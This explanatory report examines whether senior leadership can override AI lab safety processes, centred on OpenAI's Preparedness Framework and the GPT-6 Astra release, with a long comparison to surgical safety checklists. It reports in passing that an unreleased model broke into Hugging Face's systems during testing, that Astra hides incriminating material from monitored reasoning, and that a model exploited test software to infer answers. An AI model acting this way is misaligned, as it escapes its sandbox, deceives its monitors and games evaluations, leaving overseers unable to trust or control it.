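# Can AI lab safety processes withstand override by senior leadership?

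## What is a safety process at an AI lab, and what counts as overriding it?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that develop the most capable general AI models. Before releasing a model, they check whether it could do serious damage, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Each has published a safety framework, a set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it requires if it finds them. The safety process is the framework in use: the tests, the review of the results and the decision that follows.

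The frameworks resemble one another. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists features they share, including the timing of tests, the conditions for halting development, and oversight of whether the company follows its own policy. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and the law now covers some of the same matters. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document for its legal duties in California and the European Union, while keeping its own framework as the foundation.

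At OpenAI, safety reviewers advise the chief executive, who makes the decision and is also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position. The rest of this report is about whether a safety process can withstand someone with that much authority who wants to override it.

### One model's path to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The release is a good case to study because the safety process delayed it and OpenAI published a lot about the preceding weeks.

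The rules came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could significantly worsen an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical model could open an unprecedented one. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

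The development stage matters because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. In July 2026, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers who see only the finished version could not have caught this. OpenAI responded by adding a deployment gate, which bars a model from use inside or outside the company until a named review is complete. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models had to pass "blocking" tests of their behaviour and then a period of restricted use before OpenAI's staff could use them widely as coding agents. To move the gates earlier still, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*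 proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues.

Capability tests measure what a model could do if misused. OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance what score on each would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Reviewers can also ask experts to investigate further. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in cybersecurity testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

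Test scores alone rarely determine how a lab classifies a model. Astra scored 63% on one biology test with a threshold of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI chose the cautious reading and treated the model as High in biology. That was a reasonable judgment call, but a process with many such calls gives a determined executive many opportunities to influence the outcome.

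In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 outside testers worked on successive versions for several months, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Much of this work is now automated. OpenAI has a set of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

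Staff then write a Capabilities Report, which gives the test results, and a Safeguards Report, which describes the planned protections, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision.

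In Astra's case, the process delayed OpenAI's work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and was pausing any internal work with the model that did not meet new security controls. A large training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

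The 2025 framework committed OpenAI to halting development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards to match, but listed controls only up to High. OpenAI therefore had to work out what safeguards a Critical model needed when it already had the model. By mid-August it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. On 1 September it announced that Astra was indeed Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. That judgement may well be right, but outsiders had no earlier published standard to check it against.

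The last step is the system card, a public report on the model's tests and safeguards. Astra's card includes unwelcome findings. For example, the model is better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating material out of its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. OpenAI also revises its cards. Six days after release, it expanded the section on Astra's behaviour tests and added that seeing no failures in the tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

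### Five routes of override

An override is any act by a senior person that lets work go ahead although the safety process would have stopped, delayed or changed it. There are five routes, here with invented examples:

- *Rejection*: the reviewers advise holding a model back for another month, and the chief executive reads the advice and releases it on Thursday.
- *Bypass*: a head of product gives 5,000 employees a new model as a "pilot", and no report ever reaches the reviewers.
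- *Rule change*: a model scores 68% on a test where 60% counts as dangerous, and a vice-president raises the line to 75%.
- *Squeeze*: the chief executive announces a launch date that leaves the testers four days for three weeks of work.
- *Removal*: the chair of the review group objects twice to a release, the chief executive moves her to another project, and her successor approves it.

The definition depends on an act's effect, so it includes acts that break no rule. OpenAI's own framework allows its leadership to reject the SAG's advice, and a chief executive who did so would be overriding the process while complying with it. An act done in good faith can also be an override. The executive who allowed four days may sincerely have thought that was enough.

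Some routes are much easier to see than others. Rejection is visible if someone wrote down the recommendation, because the decision contradicts it. A squeeze is hard to prove because that depends on what the missing tests would have found. Rule change and removal look like ordinary management from outside, and often they are, since companies regularly revise policies and reorganise teams. OpenAI changed its rules when it rewrote its framework, but it announced the rewrite together with stricter security, and the change would count as an override only if the new text allowed something that the old one would have stopped.

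Reorganisations raise the same difficulty. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even if the newspaper is right, the change would count as removal only if some work went ahead that the old team would have held up.

### Override or exception

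A safety process that nobody could ever override would be a bad one, because reviewers make mistakes and tests have faults. OpenAI retired one of its biology tests partly because some versions of the model had used the name of a variable in the test software to work out how many correct answers each question had. An executive would have good reason to distrust a result from a test like that. Delay can also do harm. OpenAI argues that models with strong cyber skills should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, and it concedes that Astra's extra checks will sometimes stop legitimate defensive work.

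In an emergency, a full review may take too long. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for risks that develop rapidly, which speeds up the SAG's review without skipping it.

Someone must be able to depart from the rules. An exception is a permitted departure, ideally with a named approver and a written reason. Permission alone is not enough to distinguish an exception from an override, since OpenAI's leadership is permitted to reject any recommendation. It is more useful to ask who decides, on what evidence, and who finds out.

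Suppose the reviewers advise against a release because of one test, and the chief executive believes the test is faulty. She could ask an outside expert to rerun it, write down her reasons, attach the reviewers' disagreement and inform the board before the launch. Or she could just phone the launch team and tell them to go ahead. The model might go out on the same day and prove harmless either way, but only the first approach gives anyone else a chance to catch the mistake if she is wrong.

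OpenAI's framework contains a clause of this kind. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, because its restraint would then prevent less harm. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The exception is fairly demanding about evidence and disclosure but weaker about who decides, because it names no separate approver and the leadership makes the decision as it would any other.

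For ordinary releases, the weak point is disclosure. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results and its reasoning for the decision. The commitment doesn't cover the SAG's recommendation, although employees may ask for a summary of it. A member of the public could therefore read in a system card why OpenAI released a model without learning that the SAG had advised against it.

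### Why hospitals are a useful comparison

Labs have run formal reviews of this kind for only a few years. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023. Hospitals have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. Their hierarchies are steep, and the people at the top are usually experts. A junior who disagrees with them is therefore often wrong, which makes it harder to act when the junior is right. Hospitals also have formal checks meant to apply to everyone, such as checklists before surgery.

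Patient safety researchers have measured safety culture and how often staff speak up. By 2008, a chapter in *Advances in Patient Safety*, a collection edited by Henriksen, Battles, Keyes and colleagues, was already treating patient safety as a discipline with its own intellectual history and methods. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has advised hospitals to survey their safety culture every year, according to an archived guide on its patient safety website, AHRQ PSNet. For *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals*, Schwappach and Niederhauser (2019) collected 817 questionnaires from staff at six Swiss hospitals, asking how often they had safety concerns, how often they voiced them and how often they kept quiet. An AI lab could ask its own staff the same questions.

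Hospitals have not solved the problem. About one patient in ten still suffers harm during hospital care, according to *Adaptation and validation of a Korean version*, a 2024 study of a similar questionnaire. The comparison is also limited, notably because hospitals can learn from thousands of similar operations, while a lab releases a handful of models a year.

Two ideas from this research recur throughout the subject. The first is the authority gradient, the difference in power between two people that makes the junior one reluctant to challenge the senior one. The term is standard enough to have an entry in AHRQ's *Glossary*. For example, a pharmacist who phones a doctor to query a prescription faces a steep gradient if the doctor sounds impatient, and a less confident pharmacist may let the prescription through instead of pressing on. *The Power Gradient Toolkit* from ACHE, a professional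 body for American healthcare executives, uses the near-synonym "power gradient" and gives the example of a chief executive and a manager. The gradient can also be a matter of perception, as between an experienced employee and a new graduate in the same job.

The other idea is speaking up, which means voicing a safety concern to someone with the power to act on it, usually a superior. Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen (2014), in *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, reviewed 26 studies of speaking up and distinguished it from whistleblowing to the public or the authorities. They draw on a model in which employees first consider whether speaking up is safe and whether it will do any good. Fear of reprisal can make it seem unsafe, but even people who are not afraid may stay silent because they expect nothing to happen. Few of the studies directly linked speaking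 up to patient outcomes, so the research provides better evidence about why people stay silent than about how much harm their silence causes.

Silence matters for the definition of override because it can make an override unnecessary. If a tester expects the chief executive to dismiss a warning, she may soften her report or leave the warning out. The lab then goes ahead with the model on a favourable recommendation, and no senior person has rejected, bypassed or changed anything. A lab could therefore have no recorded overrides by any of the five routes.

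Hospital research covers both surgeons who skip checks in the operating theatre and hospital executives who dismiss warnings about those surgeons. The hospital executive is the closer match for a lab's chief executive, who decides what happens when the staff who run the tests raise an alarm.

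## Who can overrule a safety review under the labs' own rules?

OpenAI's rules let its chief executive overrule any safety review. Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework assigns "all final decisions" to OpenAI's leadership, including whether to release a model and whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Leadership means the chief executive or a designee, and the appendix sets no qualifications for the designee, so the head of product could in principle make the decision on a dangerous model. Inside the company, only the board of directors can reverse the decision.

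These rules come from version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025. The rewrite OpenAI began in August is meant to combine safeguards for training and release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices for training runs. It published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from training to release, on 18 November, but does not appear to have replaced version 2 by early December.

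### What the reviewers can settle themselves

The SAG mostly advises, but OpenAI also lets it make a few decisions itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and which OpenAI uses to derive its thresholds. It also decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear.

The power to decide which models a framework covers matters because an executive who could exclude a model could avoid a safety review without having to overrule one. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and any AI agent that substantially extends the frontier, even if only OpenAI staff use it. It also covers major changes to an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). Smaller updates are covered only if the model's capabilities have risen unexpectedly.

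It makes sense for reviewers to decide unclear cases, since a product team has an interest in the answer. But someone first has to notice that a case is unclear. A team that wrongly expects a small update to be harmless has little reason to ask the reviewers, even though such updates most need a review.

OpenAI made a similar mistake before the Hugging Face break-in. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it was not monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). That decision concerned monitoring rather than the framework's coverage, but in both cases a guess about how dangerous a model is determines whether anyone checks that guess.

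It is also unclear whether the chief executive could overrule a SAG ruling on coverage. OpenAI calls the SAG's determination final, but Appendix B gives all final decisions to the leadership and mentions no exception. The leadership would probably prevail, since it also chooses the SAG's members.

### Five routes that break no rule

Appendix B leaves leadership some version of all five override routes. Rejection is the most explicit. Leadership can reject the SAG's recommendations without answering its arguments or getting a second executive to agree.

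OpenAI's rules are nearly as explicit that the leadership can bypass the SAG. They add "for the avoidance of doubt" that the leadership can make decisions without the SAG, which therefore cannot "filibuster". This addresses a reasonable worry that an advisory group could turn its advice into a veto by never finishing its review. A deadline would also solve that problem, for example by letting the leadership proceed if the SAG has not answered within 14 days. As written, the clause lets the leadership decide before the SAG has met. Every covered model must still go through the automated tests before release, but the leadership can skip review by the people whose job is to interpret the results.

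OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and can remove a member by not renewing the term. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs, so replacing one person may be enough to change the group's advice. OpenAI wants regular turnover to bring in fresh perspectives, which is a benefit, but members who want another term may be reluctant to oppose the leadership that grants it.

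The leadership can also restrict a review, because it is responsible for resourcing the framework and OpenAI sets no minimum time for the work. The checks that need the most time and money are the most vulnerable. If a release needs deeper testing, OpenAI promises to bring in independent evaluators "when available and feasible", and a launch date two weeks away would rule out a three-month laboratory study without any executive having to refuse it.

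The last route is to change the rules. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and the leadership then decides, as it would on a release.

Employees can report suspected violations of the framework, and OpenAI promises to investigate. But an executive who used these powers would not be violating the framework, so a complaint would have to rest on something else, such as a missing test or a report that never reached the SAG.

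### Whether an override leaves a record

Suppose the SAG finds a model's safeguards against cyberattacks insufficient and the chief executive releases the model anyway. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to document the reports the SAG received and the SAG's decision and reasoning, but not why leadership disagreed. OpenAI publishes its reasoning for major releases, so the public would see some version of the chief executive's argument, possibly with parts removed to protect safety or intellectual property.

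OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the companion document for its legal duties, comes closer to requiring a record. For each model it covers, OpenAI documents why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. The SAG's recommendations inform this justification "as available and appropriate". An investigator could therefore compare the SAG's reasoning with the justification and find any disagreement. But OpenAI does not commit to pointing out the disagreement or to sending both documents to the board.

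The companion document sets a far lower bar for severe risk than the Preparedness Framework does. It counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI also commits in the document not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

That commitment resembles a hard stop, which blocks an action until a condition is met. But OpenAI refers readers back to Appendix B for how the commitment governs releases, and under that appendix the chief executive decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A chief executive who wants a release can therefore also declare that the condition is met.

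### Who can rewrite the rules

OpenAI lets the same person apply and amend its Preparedness Framework. The framework has no notice period for amendments and no rule against applying a new standard to a model already under review. An executive facing an unwelcome recommendation could therefore change the standard with the Safety Advisory Group's advice but without its consent.

A lab can have good reasons to amend a standard during a review. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level first, and OpenAI introduced new controls for it before publishing an update. A strict ban on changing rules during a review might have stopped OpenAI from tightening its rules. A ban only on loosening rules for a model already under review would avoid that problem.

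An earlier amendment, Version 2 of the framework, dropped persuasion as a risk category. The original 2023 framework had set the Critical threshold for persuasion at content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the risks needed society-wide solutions. It planned to handle the rest through its usage policies and misuse investigations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument "entirely unpersuasive" and replied that the need for a wider response "does not get OpenAI off the hook".

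There is no sign that the amendment let through a model that the old rule would have stopped, but it shows how much leadership can remove from a review without intervening in any particular release. OpenAI has since partly restored persuasion by listing "harmful manipulation" among the risks in its companion document. It still calls its approach exploratory and expects to address the problem mainly by monitoring models after release, so a reviewer would find it hard to hold a model back on these grounds.

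Amending the companion document involves more people. The SAG, the executive leadership, and five senior officers can propose changes. The five include the general counsel, the chief information security officer, and the Head of Preparedness. OpenAI's legal department oversees the process and decides which updates the document needs to stay adequate. Material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for compliance in the European Union.

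OpenAI also publishes a changelog, with its reasons for each material change, within 30 days of the update. This makes it harder to change a rule quietly, but the disclosure can come after a model has been released under the new rule. If OpenAI relaxed a requirement on 1 March and released a model under it on 10 March, the public might not learn of the change until 31 March. The two boards receive material changes "for oversight", but OpenAI does not say whether the boards must see the changes before they take effect. It also does not name anyone who has to approve a change, although the relevant section is called "Update and approval process".

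The following table sets out OpenAI's written rules for each kind of decision.

| Decision | Who advises | Who decides | What OpenAI must record or publish | Who else is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the framework covers an unclear case | Nobody named | SAG | SAG's decision and reasoning | Nobody named |
| Whether to release a model and accept the remaining risk | SAG | Chief executive or designee | SAG's reasoning; a justification for accepting the risk; public reasoning for major releases | SSC can ask for reports; employees can ask for a summary of the SAG's recommendation |
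| Whether to lower safeguards after a rival's release | SAG, under the ordinary process | Chief executive or designee, under the ordinary process | A public acknowledgement, with information showing that OpenAI remains more protective | The public |
| Changes to the Preparedness Framework | SAG | Chief executive or designee | SAG's decision and reasoning | Nobody named |
| Changes to the Frontier Governance Framework | Legal department oversees the process | Nobody named | A changelog for material changes, within 30 days | SSC, the board of OpenAI Ireland and the public |

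### When a rival releases first

OpenAI's rules let it lower its safeguards after a rival's careless release if it meets three conditions, which concern overall risk, public acknowledgement and staying more protective than the rival. It may lower them only in the relevant area of capability, and it must share information to prove that it remains more protective.

The argument for the clause is strongest when a rival has made a dangerous capability freely available. If anyone can download a model that writes working cyberattacks, refusing to sell a similar one protects few people and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. The argument is weaker when the rival's model has some safeguards, because an attacker who fails to get past them could then turn to a poorly protected model from OpenAI.

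The requirement to stay ahead of the rival is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, but it sets a low minimum. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a careless competitor's stopped 40%, OpenAI could drop to 45% and still be more protective. If every other lab had the same clause, each could drop to just above 40%, so the least careful company would set the standard for all of them. The condition on overall risk ought to prevent this, but each lab would assess only its own contribution, which would look small once the others had lowered their safeguards.

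The public acknowledgement is the best part of the clause because it would let outsiders challenge the decision. However, OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the SAG assesses any High or Critical model, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and the safeguards on those models. A rival's weak safeguards can therefore make OpenAI's own look sufficient in an ordinary review. OpenAI might then never formally lower a requirement, so the duty to announce an adjustment might never apply.

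### How much the framework guarantees

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri, Daniell and colleagues (2025) analysed what version 2 of the framework requires, encourages and merely allows. They concluded that it calls for the evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks and allows the chief executive to deploy models with very dangerous capabilities.

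Under OpenAI's rules, a model rated High "must have" safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release. But the leadership can accept "any residual risks", so the obligation depends on what the chief executive judges sufficient. The board could reverse that judgement, but it is not required to.

Their objection that the policy encourages the deployment of models with "Medium" capabilities also needs rewording, because version 2 abolished that label and "Low", neither of which played any part in OpenAI's decisions. The underlying objection still applies, because when a model's test scores stay below the warning level, the SAG may conclude that the model is not High and recommend no further action, even if the model gives some real help with a serious attack.

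No policy that a company can amend by itself guarantees very much, but a framework could still change behaviour by making staff produce evidence and making executives read it. It is more useful to ask how hard it would be for an executive to claim that a poor safeguard meets the standard.

ailabwatch's review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged version 2 of the Preparedness Framework (PF) "clearly better" than its predecessor, with a more sensible structure and more attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards do not say how confident OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". By contrast, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

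The critic has the stronger argument, although OpenAI does require its staff to choose how to measure each safeguard and how effective it should be. Staff set those levels separately for each release, and OpenAI describes its long list of possible safeguards as illustrative. For example, the framework has no threshold for judging whether Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on requests for help with cyberattacks is enough. A vague standard makes overrides less necessary, because an executive can argue that almost any serious effort meets it.

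### How other labs have divided the decision

Anthropic has separated some of the powers that OpenAI combines. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive shared the decision about whether to release a model with a Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy and received reports of noncompliance. If they chose to release a model, they first had to send their decision, the underlying capability report, and any internal or external feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors. They could propose changes to the policy, but the board had to approve the changes after consulting the trust.

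Neither arrangement gave the safety staff a veto. But if a chief executive had rejected their advice, people with the power to object would have known, and the chief executive could not have rewritten the policy alone. OpenAI's SSC can demand the same information, but it may first need to know there is something to ask about.

Other companies also kept the decision with management in their 2025 frameworks. Microsoft gave the final decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates, and Meta gave it to a leadership team. Google DeepMind sent its plans for handling a dangerous capability to internal governance councils, which involves more people but keeps the decision inside the company. Labs revise these documents often, so the 2025 wording may no longer be in force.

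### The case for letting the chief executive decide

There are good reasons to give one executive the last word. When one named person accepts the risk, everyone knows whom to hold responsible. If a committee could veto releases, each member might assume that someone else had checked the worrying result, and the chief executive could blame the committee for whatever went wrong. The chief executive also controls the money and staff that safeguards need. Leadership can use the same power to refuse to release a model that the SAG has approved.

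But accountability depends on other people finding out. A chief executive who secretly rejects the SAG's advice is responsible for the outcome only in theory, unless the harm is serious enough to prompt an investigation. This is a reason to disclose rejections, at least to the board, and doing so would leave the chief executive's authority intact.

Executives can also act quickly. OpenAI announced its pause on some internal work with Astra the day after concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI said the restrictions that followed the Hugging Face break-in brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". An advisory group with no authority over the research budget might have struggled to impose them.

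But this is mainly an argument for being able to stop work quickly. A two-week delay to a release is rarely an emergency, except perhaps when defenders urgently need the model to repair a flaw that attackers are already using. And stopping quickly does not always require a chief executive. OpenAI now runs automated monitors during training and testing of its more capable models whenever they use tools. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By contrast, the chief executive may go ahead with a release while the SAG still has doubts.

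## Do senior clinicians follow the checklists meant to bind them?

OpenAI's rules allow its chief executive to skip the safety reviewers. Many hospitals have tried a stricter approach in surgery, with a checklist that applies to everyone on the team, however senior. Surgical teams nearly always confirm that they have the right patient, but they often leave out the parts where a senior person has to stop and talk. Their records usually show the whole checklist as completed.

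### What the checklist requires

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud at three points in an operation.

The *sign-in* happens before the anaesthetic and requires at least a nurse and an anaesthetist, but not the surgeon. Those present confirm the patient's identity, consent, the procedure and the part of the body to be operated on. They also check for allergies, breathing risks and the risk of heavy bleeding, and make sure the blood oxygen monitor is working.

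The *time-out* comes just before the first cut. Everyone on the team gives their name and role, and together they confirm the patient, site and procedure again. The surgeon describes the critical steps, how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient may lose. The anaesthetist raises any concerns specific to this patient, and the nurses confirm that the instruments are sterile and the equipment is ready. The team also checks that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that the right scans are on display.

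The *sign-out* happens before the patient leaves the room. A nurse reads out the name of the procedure, confirms that nobody has left a needle or sponge inside the patient, and checks the labels on any specimens. The surgeon, nurse and anaesthetist then discuss the patient's recovery.

Anyone in the room can verify some of these checklist items, such as the name on the patient's wristband, but others depend on the surgeon telling junior colleagues what might go wrong.

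### Two studies with different results

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities including Seattle, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

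Governments acted quickly on this result. Britain's National Health Service started a nationwide programme within weeks, and from July 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario made hospitals report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted a checklist, more than 200,000 operations in total. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

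The eight-hospital study may have overstated the benefit. It had no control group, and people often work more carefully when they know researchers are studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found similar results whether or not an observer was in the room, but the teams without an observer still knew about the new checklist and often filled in the data sheets themselves.

One hospital's results also suggest that a single item, the timing of antibiotics, accounted for much of the improvement there. Complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, although no patient received all six safety measures the researchers tracked, either before or after the hospital introduced the checklist. The share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The study's overall result remained significant when the researchers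 removed any one site, so it did not depend on this hospital.

The patients also differed. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant either. About 61% of the Ontario operations were outpatient procedures, which few patients die from, so a checklist had fewer deaths to prevent. The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a fifth fewer deaths to slightly more, so a halving there is very unlikely but a modest benefit is possible.

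Urbach and colleagues also suggested that many Ontario teams may not have used the checklist properly. The province required no team training, and hospitals reported their own compliance, typically through a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse. After June 2010, reported compliance across the province never fell below 98%. Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, doubted such figures in an editorial covered by The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

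A Dutch hospital's results offer only weak support for this explanation. Its teams fully completed the checklist in just 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell only for those patients, by about three-quarters. But the teams were less likely to complete it in emergencies and with sicker patients, who were more likely to die anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the checklist itself helped.

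The leaders of the two studies debated the evidence in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), by Urbach, Dimick and colleagues. Urbach and Dimick called the checklist's public success "a triumph of selection bias over rigorous implementation science". They noted that the one published randomised trial, in two hospitals, had found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. Haynes and Gawande pointed to Scotland, where deaths fell by 39% during a carefully supported national programme. They also cited South Carolina, where deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of coaching and team training, with no such change in the state's other hospitals.

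The two sides agreed more than the title suggests. Haynes and Gawande accepted that the checklist's effect may not be separable from that of the training that comes with it, and Urbach and Dimick wanted hospitals to keep using the checklist because it improves teamwork. The checklist probably helps when a team takes it seriously, but an order to use it, backed only by hospitals' own reports, is weak evidence that teams do.

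### Comparing the records with what happened

Several research groups have watched teams use the checklist, and some have compared their observations with the official record. *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) used the OR Black Box, which records video and sound throughout an operation, to study operations on blood vessels in a hybrid operating room, which has advanced imaging equipment built in. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) used the same system in a gynaecological theatre in Copenhagen.

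Other researchers used observers. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (2015), Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues trained operating-room staff to observe their coworkers covertly. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (Pickering and colleagues, 2013) reports observations of operations in five British hospitals. For *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* (2019), Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues sent two trained observers into operating theatres at the University Hospital of Basel.

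| Study | Sample | According to records or hospitals | According to video or observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rennie and colleagues | 212 procedures at one Belgian centre (time-out only) | 95.5% of items completed | 46.8% of items completed |
| Møller and colleagues | 45 operations in one Copenhagen theatre | 89% of items completed | 47% of items completed |
| Pickering and colleagues | 294 operations in five British hospitals | Checklist used in 95% of operations | All information shared in 55%; active participation in 73% |
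| Biffl and colleagues | 854 observations in ten Colorado hospitals | Over 90% of hospitals surveyed in the state had introduced the checklist | Patient and procedure confirmed in 95% or more; expected blood loss discussed in 19% |
| Schwendimann and colleagues | 72 time-outs and 32 sign-outs in Basel | No comparison | 96–100% completion for nearly all time-out items; 7 of 32 sign-outs done correctly |

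The gap between the records and the video partly reflects how the researchers counted. In Copenhagen, an item counted as complete only if someone said it aloud at the right time. If a nurse read the patient's allergies silently, the researchers would have counted that item as missed. The 47% figure therefore overstates how many checks the team skipped. But the checklist is also meant to give the whole team the same information, and a silent check does not do that.

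Silent checks can't explain the missing sign-outs. The Copenhagen teams skipped the sign-out completely in nine of the 45 operations, but the medical records show a sign-out for about 42 (93%). At least six sign-outs therefore seem to have been recorded but never done. The teams had agreed to be filmed, so they may have been more careful than usual.

In the Colorado observations, teams nearly always confirmed the patient and procedure, but they discussed the anaesthetist's concerns in only 39% of cases and the expected length of the operation in 16%. Compliance with items that nurses usually handle, such as confirming that instruments were sterile, did not vary between surgical specialties, but compliance with most other items did. Biffl and colleagues concluded that nurses consistently start the review but leave many individual items to the surgeon.

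The Basel teams are an important exception because they completed almost all of the time-out. Being watched may have made them more careful, since staff openly acknowledged the observers in 22 of the 104 observations. But the teams were also watched during the sign-out, which they did correctly less than a quarter of the time, so the near-perfect time-outs probably reflect a real habit, at least in part. Senior surgeons can follow a checklist when it has become a normal part of starting an operation.

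### How clinicians avoid the checklist

The most obvious way for senior clinicians to avoid a checklist is to refuse to take part. In *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals*, which covers hospitals in Britain and Africa, a theatre worker remembered two occasions when a surgeon dismissed the check and "literally just walked away". An anaesthetist refused to give his name during the introductions because he thought everyone knew each other. These anecdotes do not show how common refusal is. In the Belgian study, teams never began the time-out in about 12% of procedures, but some may have forgotten.

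A surgeon who refuses to follow the checklist is overriding it by bypassing it, but does so in front of witnesses, any of whom could report the refusal.

Clinicians can also avoid a checklist by being absent, which is less confrontational than refusing to do it. In Basel, the sign-out failed in 25 of 32 cases because a key person was missing. The surgeon or nurses had already left, or the anaesthetist was busy elsewhere, for example with a patient who was waking up. Part of the problem is that the check is badly timed. If the team waits until the wound is closed, the surgeon may have gone, and if it starts earlier, the nurses may not have finished counting the instruments. It would therefore be unfair to call every absence evasion, although a senior surgeon is also freer than a nurse to leave before the end.

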